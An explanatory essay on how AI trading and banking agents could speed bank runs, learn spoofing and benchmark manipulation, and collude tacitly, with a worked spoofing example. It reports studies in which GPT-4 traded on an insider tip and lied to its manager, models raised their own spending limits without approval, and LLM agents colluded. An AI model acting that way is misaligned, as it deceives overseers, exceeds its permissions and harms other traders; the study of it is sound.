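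Bank runs were already very fast by March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. BTC-ECHO's German-language article *Bankansturm in Minuten?* notes that phone banking and social networks greatly accelerated the withdrawals, and that software would also remove the remaining human reaction time.

That bank was also in real trouble. It had bought bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the US government's insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. Its customers had a good reason to leave, and agents might only have brought its failure forward by a day or so. A household with $20,000 in the bank is fully insured and has little to fear, so an agent that understood deposit insurance would leave the money there. Agents could even prevent some panics this way.

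Deposit insurance doesn't stop an agent from moving money to get a better rate. If a rival bank raises its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, the household would gain $50 a year by switching. Few people would switch banks for that, but an agent would do it with no effort from its owner. BTC-ECHO describes a bank that loses its deposits this way without any customer panicking. Complementarity could then cause more withdrawals. The bank has to sell bonds or borrow at high cost to pay those who leave, which weakens it and gives customers above the insurance limit a reason to follow.

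No bank is known to have suffered a run by AI agents. But Barr said large banks were already finding AI assistants that tried to act in customers' accounts when the bank couldn't confirm that the customer had agreed. He named no banks and gave no figures, according to Infobae. Barr asked for strict authentication, technical limits on what an agent can do and explicit consent for each action. Requiring consent for each action would also slow a run, because a person would again have to approve every transfer, but it would remove much of the reason to have an agent.

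The limits need to be in the bank's own systems. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from the company Circle. Nine could raise their own spending limits without a person's approval.

### From a price fall to a cancelled loan

Share prices can fall steeply without anyone outside the market losing a job or a loan. The damage spreads beyond the market only if the fall affects lenders.

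Forced sales after margin calls can push prices down far enough that lenders lose money. Suppose a fund has put up $10 and borrowed $90 to buy shares. If the shares lose 12 percent before the fund can sell, they are worth $88 and its lender will lose at least $2. Shared models would make this worse, since funds that follow the same advice are likely to own the same assets and have to sell them at the same time.

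The lender's loss affects firms that never traded a share. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital behind $100 billion of loans, and loses $1 billion when several funds fail. To keep the same ratio of capital to loans, it must either raise $1 billion of new capital or cut its lending to $80 billion, so each dollar lost can remove up to $20 of credit. A furniture maker that expected to renew its loan may have to cancel a new workshop or lay people off.

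According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), Barr warned in his Milan speech that if AI investment reversed while hedge funds and others were heavily in debt, they might have to cut their borrowing quickly and sell assets. The Federal Reserve reported that the largest US banking groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, the vehicles that finance them, and utilities. This is the amount that could be affected, not a forecast of losses. Barr was less worried about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited.

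A lasting fall in share prices can also harm the economy without any lender failing. Households that own shares feel poorer and spend less, and companies raise less money when they issue new shares. Both effects take months. Margin calls usually take hours, and banks cut lending over weeks or longer, so prices have to stay down much longer than they do in a flash crash to cause most of these effects.

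### Would a fast crisis reverse itself?

The record of flash crashes is reassuring. The price swings of 2010 and 2014 largely reversed within the hour, no bank failed and no recession followed. Anyone who argues that machine-speed trading threatens the wider economy has to explain why it has not done so in more than fifteen years.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that high-frequency programs have narrow aims and usually trade one security or a few closely related ones. Circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far, have contained the volatility these programs cause. An AI that learns could work across many markets, anticipate a halt and sell somewhere else before it takes effect. This is possible, but the economists offer no experiment in which an agent does it.

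Prices rebound only if someone buys. After a flash crash, slower traders see that prices have fallen for no good reason, and they have the money to buy. But they may not buy if they rely on the same models as the sellers, or if they have borrowed heavily and face margin calls themselves.

Runs also don't naturally reverse the way flash crashes do. In the redemption game, the fund gives up $25 of its investments for every $100 it pays out early, and it doesn't get them back if everybody regrets leaving an hour later. A bank that regulators have closed doesn't reopen when its customers change their minds. Past flash crashes are good evidence that a brief fall in prices does little harm by itself, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if agents emptied a fund or a bank at the same speed.

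### The Federal Reserve's survey

Financial professionals have become much more worried about AI, though apparently for other reasons. In the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026, 87 percent of surveyed market contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability* put the figure for autumn 2025 at 30 percent.

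The survey had only 23 respondents, according to Mint, so 87 percent means 20 people. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York conduct it by questioning contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms. In *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, which describes the 2025 edition, the Federal Reserve warns readers not to take the answers as its own view. If the contacts were similar each time, the rise from 30 to 87 percent is still too large to dismiss as chance.

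Schroeder reports that people surveyed were concerned about cyberattacks, complicated ways of financing AI, and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would set off a broad fall in the market. Three days later, Barr added other dangers, including herding among trading models and bank runs by agents, according to CNA. Twenty people named AI as a risk in the survey, but the published accounts do not show that any of them meant trading agents.

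## Trading agents that learn to manipulate prices

The programs in the redemption game could only stay or leave. A trading agent that places and cancels orders can also influence others in the market, who see its orders and respond to them. If misleading other traders is profitable, an agent whose only goal is profit may learn to do it, even though market rules forbid it and nobody told it to.

### Four levels of initiative

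In his 2016 talk, Wellman described an imaginary arbitrage agent that he and the finance professor Uday Rajan had thought up. Its designer gives it a single instruction, to make money from price differences between markets. The agent could follow that instruction at four increasingly aggressive levels.

At level 1, the agent searches for price gaps and trades on them. It treats prices as given, like a simple program that buys at $30 and sells at $32. This is what the designer asked for, and it does some good because the trades push the two prices together.

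At level 2, the agent widens the gaps by setting off price movements, for example by spoofing. The only change is that the agent now accounts for how its own orders affect prices. The designer presumably meant gaps that already existed, but the instruction doesn't include that limit.

At level 3 the agent creates new gaps, either by inventing financial instruments or by deliberately splitting trading in an asset across several markets. This takes more than the ability to send orders, since a new instrument requires contracts and people willing to trade it. The levels rank aggressiveness rather than legality. Banks often invent instruments lawfully, so an agent could break the law at level 2 but not at level 3.

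Level 4 is the "malicious subversion of markets". Wellman's slides give no example, but cutting off a rival's price data would presumably count. An agent could do this without wanting to harm anyone, as long as it had a way to profit from a market that works badly. The original instruction doesn't rule this out, though no sensible designer would ask for it.

Published experiments with learning agents have reached level 2. Wellman suggested building public versions of the agent that would search for opportunities without trading, to give early warning of what private ones might be finding.

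### When moving a price is manipulation

The SEC defines manipulation as intentional conduct meant to deceive investors by controlling or artificially affecting the market for a security. A trade isn't manipulative just because it moves the price, since any large order can do that. A manipulator trades in order to move the price, whereas a pension fund that pushes the price up by buying a million shares wants the shares and would prefer the price to stay where it was.

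Cancelled orders are harder to judge. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 5,000 shares at $50 and wants them. Half a second later the price of a related future drops, so the market maker cancels. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that banned spoofing in 2010, defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. The market maker had no such intent, so this was not spoofing. But a spoofer could have placed and cancelled the same order at the same times, and the exchange's record would look identical.

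A long series of orders makes it easier to distinguish a spoofer from a market maker. The market maker's large orders sometimes trade, and its cancellations tend to follow news. A spoofer's large orders rarely trade, and they tend to disappear just after a smaller order on the other side of the book is filled.

A program that learned by trial and error may trade in the same pattern as a spoofer even if no one planned it. Whether a court could find intent is a separate legal question.

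### How a fake order works

Suppose the best bid for a share is $50.00, with 500 shares waiting, and the best ask is $50.01, also with 500. A trader wants to buy 100 shares without paying the ask. She adds a real order to buy 100 at $50.00 and a fake order to sell 2,000 at $50.01. The order book now has 600 shares on the buying side and 2,500 on the selling side. Other traders take this as a sign that the price is about to fall, and some of them sell immediately at $50.00. Once her real order has traded, she cancels the fake one.

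She has saved a cent per share and can now repeat the trick in reverse to sell at $50.01. But if someone accepts the fake order before she cancels it, she will have sold 2,000 shares she doesn't own.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure the tilt of a book as

ω = (shares at best bid − shares at best ask) / (shares at best bid + shares at best ask)

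A book is classed as sell-heavy when ω is below −1/3. The fake order in the example moves ω from about 0.09 to −0.61. In Apple's shares in April 2023, orders to sell immediately arrived 0.61 times a second when the book was sell-heavy and 0.18 times a second when it was roughly balanced. The orders were smaller in a sell-heavy book, so the number of shares sold per second only about doubled. This is a correlation, and genuine orders presumably caused most of those imbalances. Traders might react less to an imbalance caused by a fake order.

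Michael Coscia, whom a US jury convicted of spoofing in 2015, followed the same pattern, according to the British regulator's record of his trading. He placed an order to buy 17 lots, then orders to sell 261. His purchase went through within about a quarter of a second, and he cancelled the sell orders. He then offered the 17 lots for sale, placed orders to buy 309, sold the 17 at a price two hundredths higher, and cancelled the buy orders. The cycle took 609 milliseconds, slightly less than a chess grandmaster needs to notice checkmate. His program had to be fast, but it didn't have to learn the strategy because a person had devised it.

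### A simulated market with a spoofer

Spoofing works only if some traders use the order book to set their prices. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) built a market to test whether traders would keep doing so when a spoofer was present.

The market had either 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each with an imprecise estimate of the asset's value. Some ignored the order book and set a price at a random distance from their own valuation. Others used recent orders to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the highest expected gain. Suppose such a trader remembers six orders suggesting that a bid of 100 would succeed, and four failed bids at 100 or more. It estimates a 60 percent chance of success. If a spoofer's orders add ten more failed bids, the estimate drops to 30 percent and the trader has a reason to bid higher.

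The spoofer kept an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid, in a market where an average of only 12 or 30 units were waiting on each side. Wang and Wellman assumed that the spoofer could react instantly, so its fake order never traded. They ran each market 20,000 times with the spoofer and 20,000 times without it, keeping everything else the same.

Prices rose in every market that contained traders who read the order book. The rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65, but even with 28 it was less than about 40 units for an asset with an average value of 100,000. The effect tended to grow when most traders read the book, because each one's higher bids seemed to confirm the others' beliefs. When most traders ignored it, their orders partly corrected the error.

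The traders who read the order book lost money. Those who ignored it gained by selling to traders who were overpaying, but their gains were smaller than the others' losses. Prices also tracked the asset's value less accurately.

In a separate test, a trader that bought low and sold high made an average profit of 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without it in the smaller market, a gain of about 2 percent. In the larger market, it made 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without it, a gain of about 9 percent. Gains that small are hardly worth the risk of prison to a person, but a program that optimizes only for trading profit would still spoof.

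When Wang and Wellman let the ordinary traders change strategy, fewer of them used the order book, but in most markets some continued because the information was worth using even though some of it was false. Traders therefore couldn't be expected to end spoofing by ignoring the book. Markets where some traders used the book generally did better overall than markets where none did, even with a spoofer present. In early tests, giving more weight to recent orders made these traders harder to fool.

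*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) supports the main result with a different mix of traders. Only 10 of its 1,010 ordinary traders predicted prices from the order book, and spoofing harmed those 10. Larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit.

### Learning to spoof from profit alone

Wang and Wellman programmed their spoofer by hand. In 2016, Wellman had listed as an open question whether a machine could learn manipulation on its own. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard had already used reinforcement learning to analyse when spoofing is profitable.

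The Q-learning rule suggests how a program could discover spoofing. Suppose a program that needs to buy has learned that a small buy order is worth 1.0 in a balanced book and 1.6 in a sell-heavy one, where it is more likely to trade. The program then happens to place a large sell order, which makes the book sell-heavy. That order earns nothing itself, but the rule also credits an action with the discounted value of the best action that follows. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the large sell order's entry in the program's table rises towards 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52. This is more than the 1.0 from buying straight away, so the program learns to place the large sell order first, even though nothing in its table refers to deception.

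The example leaves out the risk that someone trades against the large order. Cartea and colleagues include this risk in their model of a market maker whose algorithm can place only ordinary orders, large or small. The algorithm observes the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the book and its own holdings, and maximises profit minus a penalty for holding too much. They count the algorithm's behaviour as spoofing when its best strategy is to place a large order and then an order on the opposite side.

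They proved that spoofing is the best strategy for a range of penalties if certain conditions hold in the order book. The smaller the penalty, the more often the algorithm spoofs, because an accidental trade costs it less. With a large enough penalty, it never spoofs. Narrower spreads also make spoofing less attractive. The conditions held in the April 2023 data for Apple, Amazon, Tesla and three other large companies, whether the algorithm acted every five seconds or twice a second.

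This is good evidence that an innocent-looking goal can make spoofing worthwhile, but it doesn't show that a real algorithm would spoof Apple's shares. The basic model assumes that a large order always tilts the order book. For most of the companies, the result still holds if this fails between a fifth and half of the time, but for Cisco and Intel the order has to tilt the book almost every time. Cartea and colleagues also worked out the best strategy themselves and assumed that a learning algorithm would find it.

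Their definition of spoofing is also broader than the law's. Sometimes the algorithm does better if the large order is filled, because it can then quickly reverse the position at a profit. In one Amazon example, this was the only kind of spoofing that was profitable. An order that the trader would be happy to have filled doesn't fit the Dodd-Frank definition well, even if it misleads people in the same way.

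*Learning Not to Spoof* replaced the programmed spoofer with a reinforcement learner rewarded only for profit, which discovered spoofing by itself. A version that lost reward whenever its behaviour resembled known examples of spoofing avoided it and still made a profit, though a smaller one. This penalty relied on known examples, which would not exist for a form of manipulation that nobody had seen before.

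### Learning to push a price up and sell

Programs can also learn to manipulate prices with real trades. This is possible in some models because large trades move the price less per share than small ones. Suppose a trade's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size and never fades. If buying one share raises the price by 1 unit, buying 100 shares one at a time raises it by 100 units, while selling all 100 at once lowers it by only 10. A trader could buy gradually at an average of about 50 units above the starting price, then sell everything near the peak.

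*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compared two ways of finding profitable price manipulation in a simulated market. The first method started with the correct form of the price equations and estimated their parameters from trading data. The second, a reinforcement learner, received the same amount of data but no equations. When prices were calm, the first method did better. When random price changes were moderate, the learner found profitable manipulation and did better than the first method, whose estimates contained errors. When prices were very volatile, neither method found any because the noise hid the effect of a trade. Real markets are also noisy, which makes accidental discovery less likely, though a firm with more data could detect smaller effects.

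Even a simple program can learn to manipulate prices. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a neural network with only 162 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in language models, learned to repeatedly accumulate an asset, push up its price and sell. It observed its holdings, the price's deviation and the day, and earned an average of 50 percent over 20 test runs. However, the cycle appeared only under the square-root assumption about how trades move prices. The profit may disappear if much of a trade's effect fades before the trader can sell, or if other traders notice the pattern and sell first.

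### Trading to move a benchmark

A benchmark is a published number, such as a share index or an average interest rate, that contracts use to decide who owes whom. The contracts can be worth far more than the trades behind the benchmark, so a trader may profit overall by losing money on those trades to move it. LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from one another, supported more than $300 trillion of loans. It relied on figures that banks reported themselves, and courts convicted several parties of manipulating it. Regulators wanted replacements based on real transactions, which are harder to falsify but can still be manipulated.

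Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a benchmark of this kind, the volume-weighted average price of every trade in the market. There were ten ordinary traders and one manipulator, which also held a contract worth 40 times the benchmark. Its total gain was

total gain = trading gain + (benchmark holdings × benchmark)

If the manipulator could raise the benchmark by 100, it would earn 4,000 on the contract, so it would still profit if it lost less than 4,000 on its trades. In other runs, its holding was −40, so it gained when the benchmark fell.

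The manipulator shifted each of its prices by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its contract. The asset had an average value of 100,000, and the manipulator could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. In every market in the study, it settled on 2,500, so it offered to trade at prices about 2.5 percent worse. It lost money on those trades but gained more than that on the contract.

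The ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator overpaid them or sold to them cheaply. The losers were people outside the market who held the opposite side of the contract. This makes benchmark manipulation harder to catch than spoofing, since the traders who see the strange orders profit from them. The manipulation still reduced the total gain from trading, because the manipulator's prices drew people into trades they wouldn't otherwise have wanted.

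The strategy in that study was also programmed. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table. The manipulator again lost money on its trades but gained more on the benchmark. The traders as a group gained, while outsiders with the opposite interest in the benchmark lost money.

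In these experiments, the designer rewards the agent for its total wealth, part of which depends on a price the agent can move. An investment firm could create the same incentive by accident if it rewarded a trading program for the value of the firm's whole portfolio. An agent rewarded only for its trading gain would have had no reason to move the benchmark.

Both studies have considerable limits. Their ordinary traders ignored the order book and didn't look for manipulation. The 2019 market had only ten of these traders, so a single trader could shift the average more easily than in a busy market. Real benchmarks often use more complicated formulas, which may be easier or harder to move.

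### Agents that can read and write

Language models give a trading agent another way to influence prices. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a reinforcement-learning agent to a language model that wrote posts on a simulated social media feed, which other traders in the market read. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of the posts.

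The learner chose the strategy and used the language model as a tool. So a language model that refuses to write obvious lies may not be enough to prevent manipulation, because a series of cheerful posts could serve the same purpose.

Insider trading is a different offence from price manipulation. It takes advantage of people who don't have the confidential news, but it pushes the price towards the asset's true value. It is relevant here because a language model can break a rule it was given in writing, whereas a Q-learner has no access to the rule.

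In the best-known test, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio. They told it that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and that management disapproved of insider trading. A trader at the same company then tipped it off about a coming merger between two other firms. GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three quarters of the runs, and in most of those it gave its manager a different reason for the trade, such as market trends. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

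The three-quarters figure is for GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same scenario in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, and Llama 3.3, which Meta had released in December 2024, also concealed insider trades. They wanted examples of deception for testing a lie detector, so their study isn't a good guide to how often the model would behave this way. No comparable rate seems to have been published for the leading models of 2026. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because the scenario has been public for years and a new model may recognise it as a test.

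### Has an agent done this in a real market?

All of this happened in simulations. Regulators, including the Dutch markets authority, have warned that algorithms might learn to manipulate prices, but no public case is known in which a trading agent learned to do so without a person's help. Coscia and Sarao both chose to spoof and used software to do it.

The objection is strongest against claims that learned manipulation is already common. Wellman told Kumar that he worried about systems learning to manipulate, but in WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* he emphasised people who would use AI to manipulate on purpose. Deliberate manipulation seems the more immediate danger, because someone who already wants to manipulate a market can give a program the right goal and tools, and doesn't need it to discover how by accident.

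Learned manipulation is harder to detect than manipulation planned by a person, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it has never happened. Investigators can look for messages in which a trader discusses a plan, but a program that discovered the strategy itself leaves no such messages. The program's owner may not know what it is doing, and an owner who did know would have little reason to publish the discovery. Investigators also can't tell from a single cancelled order why it was placed, as the order-book example showed.

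A simpler reason for the lack of cases may be that most trading programs have had little chance to learn manipulation. A program trained only on past prices and orders can't discover that a fake order fools people, because its orders can't change the recorded data. It would have to experiment in a live market, where mistakes cost money and automatic limits block large orders, or in a simulation whose traders respond to its orders.

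Such simulations can also reveal the risk of a feedback crash, so firms have a good reason to build them. But if a firm trains its programs there and rewards only profit, the programs can learn to mislead other traders at little cost or risk.

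## Collusion between trading agents without an agreement

A spoofer profits by misleading other traders. Trading agents can also profit without deceiving anybody, if they compete less hard with one another.

Suppose two funds both know that a share trading at $50 is worth $51. If each buys as much as it wants, their purchases push the price close to $51 and leave little profit. If each buys less, the price stays lower and both earn more. Tacit collusion is when competitors sustain these higher profits without agreeing or communicating. If the funds agreed by phone how much to buy, the collusion would be explicit.

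One way to test for collusion is to make one trader compete harder and watch the others. If they respond in a way that makes the extra effort unprofitable, the threat of that response was keeping the traders from competing. This test is more useful than looking for similar trades or high profits alone. Funds that all sell on the same bad news trade alike without giving up a profit to do so, and profits may be high because the traders are bad at competing.

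### When a threat is enough

Suppose two traders each earn 10 per period while both hold back. If one trades aggressively, it earns 15 in that period, but the other then does the same, and both earn 6 in every later period. The discount factor γ from the Q-learning rule measures the traders' patience.

value of restraint = 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10 / (1 − γ)

value of deviating = 15 + 6γ + 6γ² + … = 15 + 6γ / (1 − γ)

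Restraint is worthwhile if the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9γ, so γ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. When γ is 0.5, restraint is worth 20 and deviating 21, but when γ is 0.9, restraint is worth 100 and deviating 69.

A shorter punishment works only if the traders are more patient. If the other trader goes back to restraint after two periods, γ must be at least 0.72. A single period of punishment never works here, because the deviator loses at most 4 after gaining 5 from the deviation.

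Fast traders should find it easy to wait for the profits of collusion, since a profit due in one second is worth almost as much as one due now. Detecting a rival that breaks the pattern is harder, because traders in an anonymous market see the price but not who moved it. A jump may come from such a rival or from a pension fund that happened to buy. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that collusion can survive this problem if traders follow a price-trigger strategy, in which they hold back while the price stays within some limit and trade aggressively for a while whenever it crosses the limit. Since ordinary trades can also push the price past the limit, some of these punishments start when no rival has broken the pattern.

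### Lessons from shop prices

Economists first studied collusion by learning programs in markets for goods. Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020, in which Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others retaliated and then gradually returned to high prices, as *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) recounts. Klein found similar punishments when the programs took turns setting prices. Later work, reviewed in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), extended the result to programs that could observe their rivals only imperfectly.

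*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) cites a study of real petrol stations in Germany, which found that prices rose in markets with two competitors when both adopted pricing algorithms. The higher prices are consistent with tacit collusion, but they don't show how the algorithms produced them.

There was also reason to expect machines to be better than people at colluding without an agreement. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), algorithms may stick to a strategy more consistently, and they don't start needless price wars out of anger.

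These results don't carry over directly to finance, because a trader sends an order instead of setting the price, which depends on everyone's orders together. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) noted that research on collusion in financial markets had only just begun.

### Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study of collusion between trading agents is the most detailed. In each period of their simulation, traders trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option on its last day. The asset's value varies around an average of 1. Two speculators know the value in advance, and each earns the difference between the value and the price, times the amount it buys.

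A noise trader buys or sells at random, regardless of the asset's value. A group of investors ignores news, buying more the further the price falls below average and selling more the further it rises above it. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader but can't tell them apart. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

In the main version, the investors who ignore news are so active that each unit bought raises the price by only about 0.002. Suppose that the asset is worth 1 more than its average. The study's formulas then give these results, leaving out the noise trader:

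| Behaviour | Units each speculator buys | Rise in price | Profit of each speculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 |
| Cartel | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 |
| One speculator deviates from the cartel | 188 (the other buys 125) | 0.63 | 70.3 (the other earns 46.9) |

Under competition, each speculator buys the amount that is most profitable for it given what the other buys. A cartel chooses both amounts to maximise the joint profit. Its members buy a quarter less than they would under competition and earn 12.5 percent more, but each could earn even more for one period by buying more than its cartel amount.

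Dou and colleagues turn this into a score:

collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel.

They then replaced the speculators with Q-learners, programs that had a discount factor of 0.95 and no way to communicate. Each program had a memory of one period and chose from 15 order sizes. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, and a run ended when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

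### Learned punishment in a quiet market

When the noise trader's orders were tiny, the programs reached an average score of about 0.75. Their profits were about 10 percent higher than under competition.

At first the programs chose mostly at random, and large orders earned the most against a rival doing the same. Both programs therefore moved to large orders, which drove the price towards the asset's value and cut their profits. Their estimates of what large orders would earn slowly fell. Through occasional random choices, they then learned that small orders earned more in one situation, when the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value.

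Small orders also keep price moves moderate, so this situation kept recurring and the estimate for small orders kept rising. After a sharp price move, large orders still had the higher estimate. The programs therefore followed a price-trigger strategy, although neither contained any representation of a rival or a threat.

Two experiments on the trained programs support this account. In one, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the speculators. An extra order equal to 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order did not change what the programs did next. Extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent led them to trade more aggressively in the next period, all by a similar amount. This fits a trigger, because the size of the response depends on whether the price crossed the limit, not on how far. A weaker punishment continued for one more period.

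In the other experiment, the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period. That program gained and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

The researchers also trained programs that couldn't see the last price, and these scored zero. This is the strongest evidence that the high profits depended on monitoring, because the same learning method produced ordinary competition when the programs couldn't monitor prices.

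### Bad luck in a noisy market

The researchers then made the noise trader's orders a thousand times larger, so that they were typically about as big as a speculator's. A speculator could now infer little from the price about what its rival had done. Profits were again well above the competitive level, but when the researchers forced one speculator to trade more, its rival lost money and did not change how it traded.

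Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in learning, essentially the hot stove effect that led Anand's Q-learning investors to leave a sound fund. If the noise trader happens to buy when a program places a large buy order, the price jumps, the program loses money, and it stops placing large orders. After a lucky trade, the program repeats the large order and soon learns that it is less profitable than it seemed.

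Large orders have the most variable results, so they are the most likely to produce a very bad result early on. Both programs end up placing orders that are too small, and each benefits from the other's mistake. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity" and use "artificial intelligence" only for the learned punishments.

More noise weakens the trigger strategy but strengthens the bias, so the score is high when noise is low or high and lowest in between. A higher discount factor raises the score in the quiet market, as the condition for a working threat implies, but barely changes it in the noisy one. When few investors ignore the news, the bias becomes the main mechanism even if there is very little noise. The market maker then tries harder to infer the asset's value from orders, so speculators must trade cautiously to keep their information private. As a result, the price reveals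 little about whether a rival has deviated.

Whether the second mechanism counts as collusion is debatable. Dou and colleagues require only that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader could briefly gain at the others' expense by deviating. They concede that Calvano and colleagues might not count a learning bias as collusion. The commentator Aaron Brown rejects the word for both mechanisms. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent.

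His point matters for the law, which generally requires an agreement, but it doesn't change what happened in the simulation. In the quiet market, the programs gave up immediate profits and responded to deviations in a way that made deviating costly, which economists have long called tacit collusion. His objection is stronger in the noisy market, where "mutual incompetence" would also describe what happened.

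### Who loses, and how much

When speculators trade less, the price reflects less of what they know. In the example above, competing speculators close 67 percent of the gap between the average price and the asset's true value. A cartel closes 50 percent, and a pair with a score of 0.75 closes about 58 percent.

Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variation in informed orders divided by the variation in noise orders. At a score of 0.75, informativeness is roughly a quarter lower than under competition. In their simulations, higher scores also went with lower liquidity and larger pricing errors under every mechanism.

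In the quiet market, the speculators' profits came from the investors who ignored news. Each speculator earned about 54 per period, and these investors lost about 108. They would have lost about 98 even if the speculators had competed, because informed traders still profit from uninformed ones, so collusion accounts for about 10 of the loss. In the noisy market, the same investors lost 88 and the noise trader lost 20.

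Collusion between trading agents weakens financial stability even when it doesn't cause a crash and an ordinary saver might never notice it. Prices become a poorer guide to value and large orders become more expensive to absorb, which leaves the market less protected when a shock arrives.

### Agents that plan a bubble

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up study by the same three economists, lets the programs plan. An ordinary Q-learner only adjusts to past results, whereas a planning program also works out how its present trades will affect later prices. The study's market has a few informed speculators, along with trend followers who buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and arbitrageurs who would correct the price but have limited means.

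Suppose news raises an asset's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together and push the price to $108. Trend followers see the price rising and buy too, which pushes it to $112. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to $105, leaving the trend followers with an asset they overpaid for.

This is harder to sustain than simple restraint. At $112, whoever sells first gets the best price, so each speculator has a reason to sell before the others, even if the plan suited everyone at the start. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator never joins in and no bubble forms, the others have few ways to hurt it.

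The planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, using what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger" rules. When trend following was strong, they learned to create and exploit bubbles in both directions. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, gives the example of a price that rises well above the asset's value and then falls back to it. He considers this more worrying for regulators than the earlier result because it threatens stability as well as the quality of prices.

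He is probably right about the relative danger. In the earlier study the programs trade too little, while here they trade too much and then reverse. They also use an existing feedback loop, which the trend followers amplify and the speculators choose when to trigger.

The finding depends on trend followers who keep buying into bubbles even though they lose money doing so. Real trend followers might run out of funds or change their rule. The finding also depends on speculators timing their trades similarly, which is easier to achieve when they all learn in the same simulation.

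### Language models as competitors

Language-model agents don't have to discover by trial and error that competing less aggressively can raise profits, because their training text already describes it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices against each other and reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

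Agrawal and colleagues studied a setting closer to a financial market in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). Their agents were sellers in a continuous auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another. How much they colluded also depended on the model and on whether they were under oversight or pressure from a superior. Collusion through messages isn't tacit, though. Agents that settle on a minimum price this way have made an explicit agreement, even if no person knows about it, and their messages leave a record that an investigator could read.

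*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) studied bubbles in simulated asset markets with AI agents. It did not study collusion, but one result is relevant to both. Changing the agents' prompts strengthened or suppressed particular habits of reasoning, and the size of the bubbles changed significantly.

Using the same model doesn't guarantee coordination either. Anand's 30 copies of one model split when the best choice depended on guessing what the others would do. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents running the same model may share its errors, and a shared habit of trading too cautiously would raise everyone's profits without any threat. The evidence so far shows that language models can collude in some set-ups, but the results depend too much on the model and prompt to estimate how often collusion would occur in real trading.

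### Could real traders learn this?

The quickest Q-learners needed 20 million trading periods to settle, and the slowest needed 50 billion. If each period lasted one second, the quickest would take more than three years of US trading days and the slowest over 8,000 years. With periods of a millisecond, the range would be from less than a day to about eight and a half years. Few markets stay the same for that long, and a program that traded at random for much of the time would lose a great deal of money.

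Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't train such programs in live markets. Hedge funds often train them in simulations first, where a billion periods take only computing time. This answers the point about speed, but the programs in the study learned against each other, while two rival funds would each train against their own simulation of the market. Their programs would first trade against each other with real money at stake.

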